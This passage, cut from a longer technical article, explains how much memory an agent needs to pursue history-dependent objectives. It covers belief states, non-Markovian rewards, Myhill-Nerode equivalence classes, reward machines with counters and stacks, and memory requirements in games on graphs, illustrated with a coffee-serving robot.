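# What an Agent Must Remember About the Past to Pursue a Human Objective

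## Histories, memory and objectives

In artificial intelligence and control theory, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses an action. Warehouse robots and programs that answer email are examples. Much of what people want from agents depends on what has already happened. A fair share depends on the shares already handed out, and an agent asked for one coffee must know whether it has already brought it. An agent rarely keeps a full record of its past. It acts on a summary, which determines which of these aims it can achieve. The theory of how much the summary must keep comes mostly from operations research and from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards.

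### States, observations and rewards

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process, which *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes as a model of an agent and a world that interact step by step. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state of the world, the world moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance, and the agent receives a reward, a number that expresses how good the step was. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the largest expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

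The word "Markov" stands for a restriction. Once the current state and action are known, the earlier past adds nothing to the prediction of what comes next:

P(next state, reward | whole history, action) = P(next state, reward | current state, action)

Whether this equation holds depends on what the state contains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has its current camera image but no measure of its speed. The robot can be moving at different speeds when it records identical images, so the same action can lead to different places. The image is an observation, which is what the agent perceives at one step. An environment is partially observed when observations leave out part of the state. The agent's history is the full sequence of its observations and actions so far. In the most general case, a policy maps this history to an action. A memoryless policy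 uses only the latest observation.

An agent that cannot see the state can still use its history to work out how likely each state is. This probability distribution is its belief state. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate it with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The other three look alike, and a step east or west goes the wrong way one time in ten. The agent is equally likely to start on any of these three. If it steps east and does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for the four squares. After a second step east without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. An agent that knows its belief state cannot raise its expected reward by also remembering the history that produced it.

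That guarantee assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove argued in *Rewarding Behaviors* that the Markov assumption is often inappropriate, especially for rewards. A history-dependent, or non-Markovian, reward also depends on earlier events. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an emergency shutdown at a nuclear plant, where operators must carry out the steps in a particular order.

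### The coffee example

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) describes a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for one earlier and has not had it yet. In a slightly simplified version, each minute either somebody in an office asks for coffee or the room is quiet, and the robot can serve only in a quiet minute. A second request before the first cup arrives changes nothing. The empty cup goes straight into the dishwasher, so a coffee leaves no trace once somebody has drunk it.

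| What has happened so far | View now | Coffee due? | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has asked | Quiet room | No | Wait |
| Request | Quiet room | Yes | Serve |
| Request, coffee served | Quiet room | No | Wait |
| Request, coffee served, request | Quiet room | Yes | Serve |

The assistant sees the same room in all four rows, but the right action varies, so no rule based only on the current view can get every row right. One bit of memory is enough. The assistant sets the bit to 1 when somebody asks for coffee, sets it to 0 when it serves, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It doesn't need to store when the request came or how many coffees it has already served. The bit sorts all histories, however long, into two groups.

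Gaon and Brafman point out that without the bit, the agent may learn never to make coffee or always to make it, depending on how often people ask and how much a coffee costs to make. Suppose a request comes in any given minute with probability *q*, a coffee that is due earns 1, and every coffee costs *c*, due or not. An assistant that serves in every quiet minute (one without a request) fills a real order only when the previous minute brought a request, so it earns *q* − *c* per quiet minute on average. An assistant that never serves earns nothing. If *c* is 0.2, never serving is the better of these two rules when *q* is 0.1, and always serving is better when *q* is 0.5, earning 0.3. An assistant with the bit earns *q*(1 − *c*), or 0.08 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Kaelbling and colleagues note that some randomness can help an agent without memory. Here, when *q* is 0.1, serving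 at random in about one quiet minute in seven earns roughly 0.034, which is better than never serving but less than half of what the assistant with the bit earns.

The view and the bit together are a sufficient summary for this objective, meaning that an agent restricted to them can do as well as one that sees the whole history. The full history is always a sufficient summary too, but useless in practice. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give two conditions that together guarantee sufficiency. An agent must be able to predict both the expected reward of each action and the summary's next value as accurately from the summary as from the history. They prove that the best policy computed from such a summary matches the best policy computed from the history. In one of their examples, a machine wears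 out unseen between inspections. To decide when to stop and inspect it, the operator needs to know only its condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then.

### Enough to judge, to act or to predict

"Enough memory" can mean enough to judge whether the objective was met, to act well, or to predict what the agent will observe. A summary of the past can be enough for one of these purposes but not another.

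A judge must be able to tell whether any given course of events earned the reward. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, call a set of remembered facts sufficient for a condition on the past if those facts and the current state determine whether the condition holds. A reward machine, a finite-state machine that reads events and outputs rewards, stores such facts in its state. To act well, an agent needs enough memory to achieve the best possible score. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) defines the smallest memory as the fewest past observations that still allow some policy to achieve the value attainable with the full history.

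Choosing the best action can take less memory than judging whether an action earned a reward. If the penalty for serving a coffee is above 1, the best policy is never to serve, which requires no memory. Judging whether a particular cup was due still requires the bit. Bacchus and colleagues make the same point about a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. If bad weather makes any attempt too risky, the time of the order doesn't affect what the agent should do, although it still determines whether a delivery would count.

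Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, prove a limit on how far back an agent must look. They define one memory length as the number of recent steps needed to predict the reward as well as the whole history would, and another as the number needed to predict the next observation equally well. Some optimal policy looks no further back than the larger of the two, and it may need far less. In simulated locomotion tasks where the score arrives only at the end, for example, the reward depends on the entire episode, but the best policy needs only the current observation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, tested networks on this kind of task by delaying the rewards in simple tasks by a fixed number of steps. The best policy still needs no memory after this change, and they found that networks with memory did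 no better than a network without it.

Memory length, or how far back an agent must remember, differs from memory size, or how much it must store. If the coffee machine is broken all morning, the relevant request may be hundreds of steps back. No fixed window of recent minutes is sure to include that request, but one bit is enough to record it.

An agent can also need more memory to act than to judge the outcome. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives an example. An agent moves between four areas and perceives only which one it is in. It earns a reward for sitting on a sofa after it has visited a toilet. The toilet is behind a locked door, and the key is in another room. Judging the outcome requires remembering only whether the agent has reached the toilet, so the smallest machine that predicts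 the reward has two states. But an agent in the corridor with only that machine for memory cannot tell whether to fetch the key or try the door.

The memory an agent needs for prediction can differ from the memory it needs for its objective. If the office had a television, forecasting the next picture would take some memory of the programme, which would not help with the coffee. Subramanian and colleagues give a formal example, a world with two parts that change independently and a reward that depends only on the first. The first part is a sufficient summary for pursuing the reward, but it does not predict the next observation. An agent may also need to remember something that does not help prediction. If requests come at random and nobody complains about a missing coffee, the order bit does not improve a forecast of the room, so a predictive state, a summary made of the probabilities of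 future observations, can leave it out.

This is consistent with the results of Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), which require summaries to predict rewards. *Bridging State and History Representations* shows that a summary that predicts observations and rewards also predicts its own next value, and that a summary that predicts its own next value and rewards is enough for computing the best policy. The reverse implications can fail. Without the reward requirement, a summary could predict every view of the office as well as the full history does and still leave out the order bit.

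### A hidden world and an objective about the past

An agent may need memory because part of the world is hidden or because its objective refers to the past. If the coffee machine has an opaque water tank, the assistant has to keep track of refills, even though the objective of not running dry depends only on how much water is in the tank now. To isolate the second reason, suppose that everything in the office is visible. The tank has a gauge, every cupboard has a glass door, and the assistant's belief state contains no uncertainty about the room. The assistant still cannot tell from the room whether a coffee is due, because the room can be in the same state after a request as after the coffee has been served. The guarantee that comes with belief states does not apply here, because it covers only Markov rewards.

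Formally, the second reason reduces to the first, because the person who asked for the coffee remembers asking, and a complete description of the present would therefore include the unmet request. Gaon and Brafman observe that, pathological cases aside, one can always add information to the state until the reward becomes Markovian. Wu and colleagues treat history-dependent rewards and history-dependent transitions as separate problems, but they nonetheless model the visit to the toilet as a hidden part of the current state. The distinction is still useful in practice because the remedies differ. A gauge solves the problem of the tank, but an extra camera in the room can't recover a spoken request from an hour ago unless somebody wrote it down. An order slip beside the machine stores the remembered bit outside the assistant.

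Recent robotics benchmarks make a similar distinction. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that a task does not require memory just because it is long or objects block the view. For a task to count as needing memory in *Robocasa-Mem*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) require that two histories lead to the same view but have no acceptable response in common. They then separate "environment memory", such as which of two cups has sugar dissolved in it, from "process memory", such as counts and unfinished duties. These categories match the two reasons only roughly, since a count of sugar cubes dropped into hot chocolate is also a hidden fact about the drink. Another of their tasks, in which the robot must press a button once for every drawer it has checked, is a clearer case. If the robot shuts each drawer after checking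 it, even seeing what every drawer contains would not reveal how many it had checked.

Chen and colleagues built a robot controller with a separate store for each kind of memory, which raised average success over nine household tasks from 16.2% to 24.2%. The gains were mostly in recalling hidden properties of objects, while results on process memory were inconsistent. The new controller also had better 3D vision, so the improvement was not due to memory alone.

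### Too little memory and too much

When a summary merges histories that require different actions (also called aliasing), the agent ends up with a proxy objective, a goal it can pursue with the memory it has, such as always or never serving coffee. A summary that holds more than the objective needs can lead to spurious conditioning, in which the agent's actions depend on features of the past that were only correlated with the right action in training.

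Surplus memory can look like an advantage at first. In one of Gaon and Brafman's experiments, a robot on a small grid earned a reward for picking fruit only after it had cleaned up every stain. One of their methods learned an overly large automaton that fitted that map. Another learned automata that partly encoded where the objects happened to be, and it scored slightly better on that map than a learner that had the correct automaton from the start.

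## The fewest distinctions that decide whether an objective has been met

The correct automaton in Gaon and Brafman's fruit-picking experiment is a finite automaton, a machine that reads events one at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Straubing and Weil (2010), in *An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic*, describe a vending machine that sells coffee for 25 cents and takes coins of 5, 10 and 20 cents. It has six states, one for each total below the price (0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 cents) and one for 25 cents or more. The order of the coins doesn't affect whether the customer has paid, so the machine keeps only the total. A finite automaton's current state summarizes its history and contains everything the automaton can use about the past.

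A theorem that goes back to John Myhill and Anil Nerode in the late 1950s gives the size of the smallest automaton that can decide whether a history meets an objective. An agent that only has to act well sometimes needs fewer distinctions than that automaton, but in the locked toilet example the agent needed more.

### Histories with the same future

Suppose that an objective is a condition that every finite history either meets or fails. To decide whether a judge can merge two histories, it is not enough to compare their verdicts now. A customer who has paid 5 cents and one who has paid 20 are both still short, but another 5 cents is enough for only one of them. The right test covers every possible continuation. Two histories *h* and *h′* are equivalent if, for every sequence *w* of further events, including the empty sequence,

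*h* followed by *w* meets the objective ⇔ *h′* followed by *w* meets the objective

This relation sorts all histories into equivalence classes. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can decide whether the objective has been met exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class.

One state per class is enough. The automaton starts in the class of the empty history, and each event moves it from the class of the history so far to the class of that history plus the new event. The next class is the same for every history in the current class, because equivalent histories remain equivalent when the same event follows both. A state counts as a success if the histories in its class meet the objective.

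An automaton with fewer states than there are classes cannot correctly judge every history, because two histories from different classes must lead to the same state. For some continuation, the objective holds after one of these histories and fails after the other. But the automaton reads that continuation from the same state in both cases, so it ends in the same state and gives the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. This argument requires only that the current state and the next event determine the next state, so it also applies to a notebook or a neural network whose contents change deterministically.

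Straubing and Weil show how an automaton can have more states than it needs, using the task of detecting three *a*'s in a row in a string of *a*'s and *b*'s. One automaton keeps the last two letters, so it has different states for "bab" and "abb", although every continuation gives both strings the same verdict. A smaller automaton keeps only the length of the current run of *a*'s. Straubing and Weil also describe a procedure for shrinking any automaton to the minimum. It removes states that no history can reach and marks every pair of states whose verdicts differ. It then marks any pair that some event sends to a marked pair, repeating this until no new marks appear. Finally, it merges the states in each unmarked pair, since no continuation leads them to different verdicts. The result is unique except for the names of the states.

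### The two classes of the coffee example

One condition for the office assistant is that no order is outstanding. As before, a second request changes nothing while the first is still open. The empty history and the history "request" belong to different classes, because only the empty history meets the condition. The history "request, coffee, request" belongs in the same class as "request", because in both cases a coffee would clear the order, while another request or a quiet minute would leave it open. The same reasoning puts every other history into one of these two classes, which correspond to the two values of the assistant's bit.

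The number of classes depends on what the judge has to certify. If a single unrequested coffee makes a history fail permanently, there is a third class, made up of histories that fail however they continue. There are also three classes if the judge must say whether the latest event was a coffee that was due, because "request, coffee" then passes and the empty history fails, even though nothing is due after either. A machine needs only two states for this second task if it gives a reward at the moment of serving, instead of attaching a verdict to the state it ends up in.

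### How the number grows with the objective

The same test gives the size of the smallest automaton for other common objectives. In the table, an errand done out of order doesn't count.

| Objective | What the judge must remember | Classes | Classes when *k*, *B* or *C* is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order outstanding | Whether a coffee is due | 2 | 2 |
| *k* errands in a fixed order | How many are done | *k* + 1 | 11 |
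| *k* errands in any order | Which ones are done | 2^*k* | 1,024 |
| At most *B* uses of a resource | Uses so far, or "too many" | *B* + 2 | 12 |
| Exactly as many coffees as requests | The difference between the two counts | Infinitely many | Infinitely many |
| The same, with at most *C* requests open | How many are open | *C* + 1 | 11 |

Suppose that the errands have a fixed order, and that one history has completed two of them and another has completed five. Carrying out errands six to *k* finishes the list after the second history but not after the first, so the judge cannot merge them. When the order is free, any two different sets of completed errands need separate states, because one set contains an errand that the other lacks. Doing everything missing from the set with that errand completes the list in that case but not in the other. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in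 *Reward Machines*, describe a robot that must fetch coffee and mail in either order and then take both to an office. Their machine has four states before delivery, or 2². For ten errands, allowing any order raises the memory needed from 4 bits to 10.

A limit of *B* uses requires one class for each count from 0 to *B*, because histories with different counts have different numbers of uses left. Histories over the limit can no longer meet the objective, so they all share one more class.

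Matching coffees to requests is different because, in this version, every request adds to the queue. Making *n* coffees meets the objective after *n* requests, but not after any other number. Each *n* therefore has its own class, and no finite automaton can decide whether the objective has been met. Straubing and Weil prove the same for any condition that two events must occur equally often. A cap on the queue makes the number of classes finite again. With a cap of *C*, there are *C* + 1 classes, assuming that the office turns away new requests when *C* are open and that the coffee machine won't run without an open request.

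These counts cover every conceivable sequence of events, including some that the environment may never produce. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that several machines can encode the same reward, because they may differ on sequences that never occur. For example, if a one-way corridor takes the robot past its errands in a fixed order, a judge who sees only that robot needs *k* + 1 states instead of 2^*k*. If a second door lets the robot do the errands in any order, the judge needs all 2^*k* states again.

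*Constructing Concise Characteristic Samples for Acceptors of Omega Regular Languages* (2022) points out that the theorem also has no direct counterpart for objectives about a run that never ends. Suppose the objective is that coffee keeps coming forever. No finite past affects whether this objective is met, so all finite histories are equivalent and form a single class. But a machine that accepts or rejects an endless run by which states keep recurring needs more than one state, because a single state would recur whatever happened. Adding a second state, for "the latest event was a coffee", solves the problem.

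### Reward machines

An automaton gives a yes or no, whereas a learning agent needs rewards at each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine over a set of named events, such as "coffee served". It consists of:

- a finite set of states *U*, with a starting state *u*₀, and possibly some terminal states that end the task
- a transition function δᵤ, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the named events that have just occurred
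- a reward function δᵣ, which gives the reward for the step and, in the simple version, depends only on the machine state and those events

When action *a* takes the environment from state *s* to state *s′*, a labelling function *L* returns the set of named events that occurred, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). The machine then moves from state *u* to *u′* = δᵤ(*u*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)), and the agent receives the reward.

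In the coffee example, where each cup costs *c*, the reward machine has two states. If no named event occurs, the state stays the same and the reward is 0.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee due | Request | Coffee due | 0 |
| No coffee due | Coffee served | No coffee due | −*c* |
| Coffee due | Request | Coffee due | 0 |
| Coffee due | Coffee served | No coffee due | 1 − *c* |

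Judged by the room alone, this reward is history-dependent. The solution is to treat the pair (*s*, *u*) of room and machine state as the state of a larger decision process. Its transition probabilities are

P((*s′*, *u′*) | (*s*, *u*), *a*) = P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) if *u′* = δᵤ(*u*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)), and 0 otherwise

The machine's state changes deterministically, and the reward depends only on the current pair of environment and machine states, the action and the next environment state, so the reward is Markov in the larger process. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy for the larger process earns the same expected return in the original task. If the environment's own state is Markov, standard learning algorithms apply directly to the larger process and keep their guarantees.

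Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, tested what happens when an agent receives such rewards but cannot see the machine's state. The agent had to visit four lettered squares on a grid in the right order. Moving onto square C was correct if the agent had already visited A and B, and otherwise ended in failure. Over 1,000 training episodes, agents that could see the machine's state learned to succeed every time, while agents that couldn't see it did not learn the task reliably. The successful method normally gives small extra rewards for progress, but a version without them learned just as well, so those rewards don't explain the difference. The result matches what the theory predicts, though it comes from a single small task.

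Each additional machine state adds to the pairs of environment and machine states that the agent has to learn about. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) compares upper limits on regret, the shortfall that an agent builds up while it learns. Let *O* be the number of environment states, *A* the number of actions, *Q* the number of machine states and *E* the largest number of relevant labels in any machine state. For a standard algorithm that treats the pairs as unrelated, one limit grows in proportion to *QO*√*A*. For an algorithm designed around the machine, it grows in proportion to √(*Q*²*E* + *O*²*A*). With 100 environment states, 4 actions, 10 machine states and 2 labels, these expressions come to 2,000 and about 200. They leave out constants, logarithms and factors that the two limits share, and they compare guarantees,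 not measured performance.

The saving is possible because the room works the same way whether or not a coffee is due. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this fact in a method that trains the agent on several cases from each step. For every machine state, the method calculates what the reward and the next machine state would have been, and it trains the agent on all of the results. A robot that enters the office without coffee can still learn how to get there when it has some.

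### Counters, stacks and stored values

According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, a reward machine with a single state can express any Markov reward. Reward machines can also express a history-dependent reward if it depends on the past only through finitely many regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. They cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has reached a certain place, but they can count up to a fixed limit, as with the budget of *B* uses. This is the same boundary as in the Myhill-Nerode theorem, because finite automata recognise exactly the regular patterns.

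Several groups have since added other kinds of memory, which can grow but have a finite description. The theorem still applies to them, so an objective with infinitely many classes still requires infinitely many possible memory contents.

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters that a reward machine can raise, lower and test for zero. A single counter can match coffees to requests by going up with each request and down with each coffee. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each item and delivers everything. The machine for this task has three non-terminal states and two counters, however much mail there is. A reward machine without counters needs a separate state for each combination of stage and counter values, so it grows with the largest amount of mail allowed. In principle, two counters are enough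 to express anything that a computer can check. The agent still has to learn what to do at different counter values, and Bester and colleagues keep the number of these values finite by limiting the length of an episode.

A stack is a store that gives direct access only to its most recent item. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds one to a reward machine so that the machine can reward an agent for finding treasure in a maze and then returning by the same route. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in and removes one for each correct step on the way back. With four directions, there can be up to 4^20 (about 1.1 trillion) sequences of 20 moves, each requiring a different return. Counters can store a route as one large number, but the paper proves that, for a similar task, the number of counter values must grow exponentially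 with the length of the episode. The number of possible stack contents can grow just as fast. The agent needs only the top item to choose the next step back, although judging the whole return requires the entire route.

In experiments by Varricchione and colleagues, an agent that saw only the top item of the stack learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20, while an agent that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest. One of two agents with counters also learned it only in the smallest maze, and the other never learned it. Varricchione and colleagues attribute the counter agents' failures mainly to the very large number of counter operations, which probably used up the time allowed for an episode. On a simpler task of matching two counts, the better counter agent did about as well as the agent that saw the top of the stack. They recommend choosing between stacks and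 counters case by case.

Donnelly and colleagues allow a machine to store values and compare them. In one task, the agent reads a number from one square and must later visit another square that many times. Their machine handled every number they tried, from 1 to 10. The counting automata failed above 3, but only because they had been built for numbers up to 3, so the result shows that stored values make the task easier to specify, not that counters could never handle it. Donnelly and colleagues also analyze a task in which the right next step depends on whether a count has reached a threshold *M*. A reward machine needs *M* separate branches for this, and so does a counting automaton that can test only for zero. With stored values, the description stays the same length whatever *M* is. But the set of possible memory contents can then be infinite, and if it is, standard table-based learning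 methods are no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. The tasks in the experiments needed only finitely many memory contents.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

A reward machine reads only the labels that a labelling function assigns to a history, so two histories with the same sequence of labels always leave it in the same state. Suppose a designer defines a label for "coffee served" but not for "request". Two mornings that differ only in whether there was a request then produce the same labels, and the machine can't distinguish them. Adding states, counters or stacks doesn't help, because the machine would still read the same labels.

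A vague label has a similar but milder effect. As Bourel and colleagues note, different situations and actions can share one label. If a "drink served" label covers both tea and coffee, the machine cannot distinguish the right drink from the wrong one. The agent acts on the environment's state as well as the machine's, so it may still see the cup at the time, but an unlabelled event that leaves no trace is lost by the next step. In partly hidden environments, *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) defines labels on observations and actions, so no label can record a request made out of the microphone's range.

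One remedy is to leave nothing out. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes labels as "knowledge provided by the user" and suggests that, if the user has none, the labelling function can return the raw step. The machine then has access to everything in the environment's state, but with 100 states and 4 actions it may have to handle up to 40,000 different inputs. A long list of named events also produces many inputs, since ten events that can occur in any combination give 1,024. *FORM* (2025) describes a system that infers reward machines from experience, in which the number of candidate rules grows with the number of named events and roughly with the square of the number of states.

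A well-chosen vocabulary can make the machine much smaller. Suppose a robot earns a reward for cleaning all *k* stains off a floor. If each stain has its own label, the machine needs up to 2^*k* states to track which ones the robot has cleaned. With a single label for "stain removed", it needs only *k* + 1, because each stain can be removed only once. If the robot can see the whole floor, a label for "no stains left" reduces this to two, because the stains still visible on the floor show what remains to be cleaned and the machine doesn't have to track it.

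Evaluating some labels requires memory beyond the reward machine's states. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) builds labels from signal temporal logic, a language for conditions on how measured quantities change over time, and has to keep the environment's history to evaluate them. A reward machine may need only one state to use a label such as "the water has stayed above 90 degrees for ten minutes", but something has to track the temperature for those ten minutes. A count of the memory an objective requires should therefore include whatever the labelling function stores.

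Designers can also start from a description in ordinary language. Bester and colleagues used ChatGPT to translate a task, delivering one item of mail without breaking any decorations, into a formal specification, and then produced the automaton from it. *RM-VLM* (2026) turns natural-language task descriptions into reward machines that work from images. If the description leaves out the decorations, the resulting machine may have no label for breaking one.

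An assistant can have a label in memory and still fail to update it when an event occurs. How long the error lasts depends on the objective. If the assistant misses a request for coffee, the next request it hears corrects its memory. But if it misses one use of a limited resource, its count stays one too low for the rest of the run, and it may exceed the limit while its record shows that it has complied.

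## The fewest memory states needed to act well

An agent can sometimes keep within a limit without counting. Suppose a delivery robot may take a goods lift at most ten times, and it always follows the route with the fewest lift rides. If any route keeps within the limit, this one does, so the robot doesn't need to remember how many rides it has taken. A judge who must check whether any robot, even a careless one, kept within the limit still needs 12 states, one for each count from 0 to 10 and one for going over the limit.

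*Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* distinguishes a specification, which sets out everything an agent is allowed to do, from a behaviour, which is what one agent actually does. The Myhill-Nerode classes of a specification measure the memory needed to check every possible course of events against it, but an agent needs only enough memory to produce one behaviour that complies. For example, no finite automaton can check whether an office has served exactly as many coffees as people requested, but an assistant that serves each request at once can keep the two numbers equal with a single bit of memory. If the coffee machine breaks down and requests pile up, the assistant has to count them, so the memory it needs depends on the environment as well as the objective. The theory of games on graphs deals with how much memory is enough in every environment.

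### Games on graphs

In a game on a graph, an agent and its environment move a token between points, called vertices, along arrows, called edges. Each vertex belongs to one of the two players, who chooses the next edge from there. Each edge has a colour that stands for an event, much like a label in a reward machine. The game never ends, so it produces an endless sequence of colours, and the objective is the set of sequences that win for the agent. Randour explains in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that the basic model is a worst-case one, so a winning strategy has to succeed whatever the environment does.

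The agent's memory is a finite-state machine, and the agent chooses each move based on the machine's state and the current vertex. An agent with one memory state is memoryless. The memory requirement of an objective is the smallest number of states that lets the agent win every game it could win with unlimited memory.

The machine can update its state in two ways. A colour-only memory (called "chromatic" in the literature) updates based only on the colour of each edge, so the same machine works in every graph. A graph-fitted memory ("chaotic") updates based on the edge itself. It sometimes needs fewer states, but a designer has to work out its updates separately for each graph.

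Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn (2022), in *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later*, give a small example in which the colours *a* and *b* must never both occur. The environment first picks one of them, and the agent must then pick the same one. The agent needs two memory states to do this, but the minimal automaton for the objective has four, which record whether neither colour, only *a*, only *b*, or both have occurred.

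An objective that rules out certain finite sequences, as this one does, is a safety objective. A reachability objective requires one of certain finite sequences to occur eventually. Either kind is regular if a finite automaton can recognise those sequences. The minimal automaton always provides enough memory for a regular objective, because an agent that knows the automaton's state only has to avoid or reach a particular state, which takes no further memory. The agent may need fewer memory states than the automaton has, if it can merge some of them.

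### Histories that an agent can merge

Bouyer, Fijalkow and colleagues (2022), in *How to Play Optimally for Regular Objectives?*, compare histories by the continuations that win after them. For two histories *h* and *h′*,

*h* ≼ *h′* if every continuation that wins after *h* also wins after *h′*

In that case *h′* leaves the agent at least as well placed as *h*. Histories in the same Myhill-Nerode class are equally well placed. With a limit of ten lift rides, a history with three rides is better than one with seven, and any two histories are comparable. When *a* and *b* must not both occur, a history with only *a* and a history with only *b* are incomparable, because continuing with *a* forever wins only after the first and continuing with *b* forever wins only after the second.

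An agent needs different memory states after incomparable histories. If *h* and *h′* are incomparable, one continuation wins after *h* but not *h′*, and another wins after *h′* but not *h*. Bouyer and colleagues construct a graph in which both histories lead to the same vertex, where the agent has to choose between these two continuations. An agent with the same memory state after both histories makes the same choice, so it loses after one of them.

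For a safety objective, an agent can merge comparable histories by acting as though the worse one had happened. Suppose one memory state covers several classes, which the order ranks from worst to best. At each vertex, the agent finds the worst of these classes from which it could still win and makes the first move of a plan that wins from that class. The true class is at least as good, so the plan wins from the true class too, and the agent can still win after the move. It then repeats the reasoning at the next vertex. A colour-only memory is therefore sufficient for a regular safety objective, in every graph, exactly when it never merges incomparable histories.

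The 12 classes for a limit of ten uses form a single ranking, so a memoryless agent can keep within the limit whenever that is possible. One memory state can be enough even when there are infinitely many classes. Colcombet and colleagues show this for the objective of never letting an energy level fall below zero. In the office, the equivalent is never serving more coffees than people have requested. A judge must keep an unlimited count of open requests, but any two histories are comparable because having more open requests always leaves the assistant better placed.

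The drawback of merging these histories is that the assistant becomes more cautious. In a room where it can either serve or wait, it always waits, because it acts as though no request were open. This still satisfies the objective, which forbids surplus coffees but does not require the assistant to serve any.

### When the agent has to get something done

Caution is not enough for a reachability objective. Suppose a coffee machine has a button for grinding and a button for brewing but no lights, and the objective is to grind at least once and brew afterwards. The three classes (not ground, ground but not brewed, and done) form a single ranking. But a memoryless agent presses the same button every time, so it either only grinds or only brews and never meets the objective.

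Bouyer and colleagues, who use an abstract version of this example, therefore add a condition about progress. Suppose that a history *h* leads to some memory state, and that a further sequence *w* brings the memory back to the same state. If *w* leaves the agent strictly better placed, then repeating *w* forever must win:

*h* ≺ *hw* ⇒ *hwww*… meets the objective

Grinding breaks this condition for a memoryless agent. The first grind makes progress and leaves the memory unchanged, but an agent that only grinds never makes coffee.

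To prove the condition is necessary, Bouyer and colleagues construct a vertex that the agent reaches after *h*. One edge starts a loop that produces *w* and returns to the vertex, and another leads to an exit where the agent wins only if it has completed the loop. The agent should go round once and then leave. Since its memory is the same before and after the loop, it either leaves too early or goes round forever.

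For regular reachability objectives, the two conditions together are also sufficient. The agent again assumes the worst class from which it can still win, so it never overestimates its progress. Among the plans that win from there, it follows the one with the quickest guaranteed win. If its estimate kept falling back, the agent would be repeating a loop that makes progress, and by the second condition such a loop eventually wins. If the estimate stops falling back, every move brings the guaranteed win closer.

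Safety objectives always meet the progress condition. If going around a loop once improves the agent's position, repeating the loop cannot make that position worse, so the loop never leads to failure.

In a longer example from Bouyer and colleagues, the objective is to produce *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a* in that order, possibly with other *a*'s and *b*'s in between. The minimal automaton has six states, one for each number of letters found so far, from zero to five. Two memory states are enough to record whether the latest letter was *a* or *b*, with the *b* state also serving as the starting state. The six classes form a single ranking, so the agent never merges incomparable histories. Any sequence that makes progress and returns the memory to the same state must contain both letters, so repeating it eventually completes the pattern.

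The table follows an agent that can choose either letter at every step.

| History | Letters found | Memory state | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | Latest was *b* | *a* |
| *a* | 1 | Latest was *a* | *b* |
| *a*, *b* | 2 | Latest was *b* | *a* |
| *a*, *b*, *a* | 3 | Latest was *a* | *b* |
| *a*, *b*, *a*, *b* | 4 | Latest was *b* | *a* |
| *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a* | 5 (won) | Latest was *a* | *b* |

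The memory state after the fifth move is the same as after the first, so the agent cannot tell that it has won and keeps alternating. By the same argument, an agent needs 100 states to recognize an alternating pattern of 99 letters but only two to produce it. The extra moves do no harm here, because a reachability objective, once met, stays met. If *a* meant washing a shirt and *b* meant rinsing it, an owner who wanted exactly three washes would have a different objective, and the agent would have to count the washes.

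### Memory fitted to one graph

For safety objectives, Colcombet and colleagues prove that the graph-fitted requirement equals the size of the largest set of classes in which no two are comparable. If there are infinitely many classes, the proof needs a further assumption about the order or the graph. A graph-fitted memory state can mean different things at different vertices, so at each vertex the agent has to separate only the worst classes from which it can still win there. No two of these classes are comparable, so there are never more of them than in that largest set.

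Bouyer and colleagues show with four colours that a colour-only memory can need more states. In their example, the agent loses if *a* and *b* both occur, in either order, and *c* and *d* then both occur as well. Any *c* or *d* before the first pair is complete does not count. The minimal automaton has seven states:

- neither *a* nor *b* so far
- only *a*
- only *b*
- the first pair complete
- the first pair complete, then only *c*
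- the first pair complete, then only *d*
- both pairs complete

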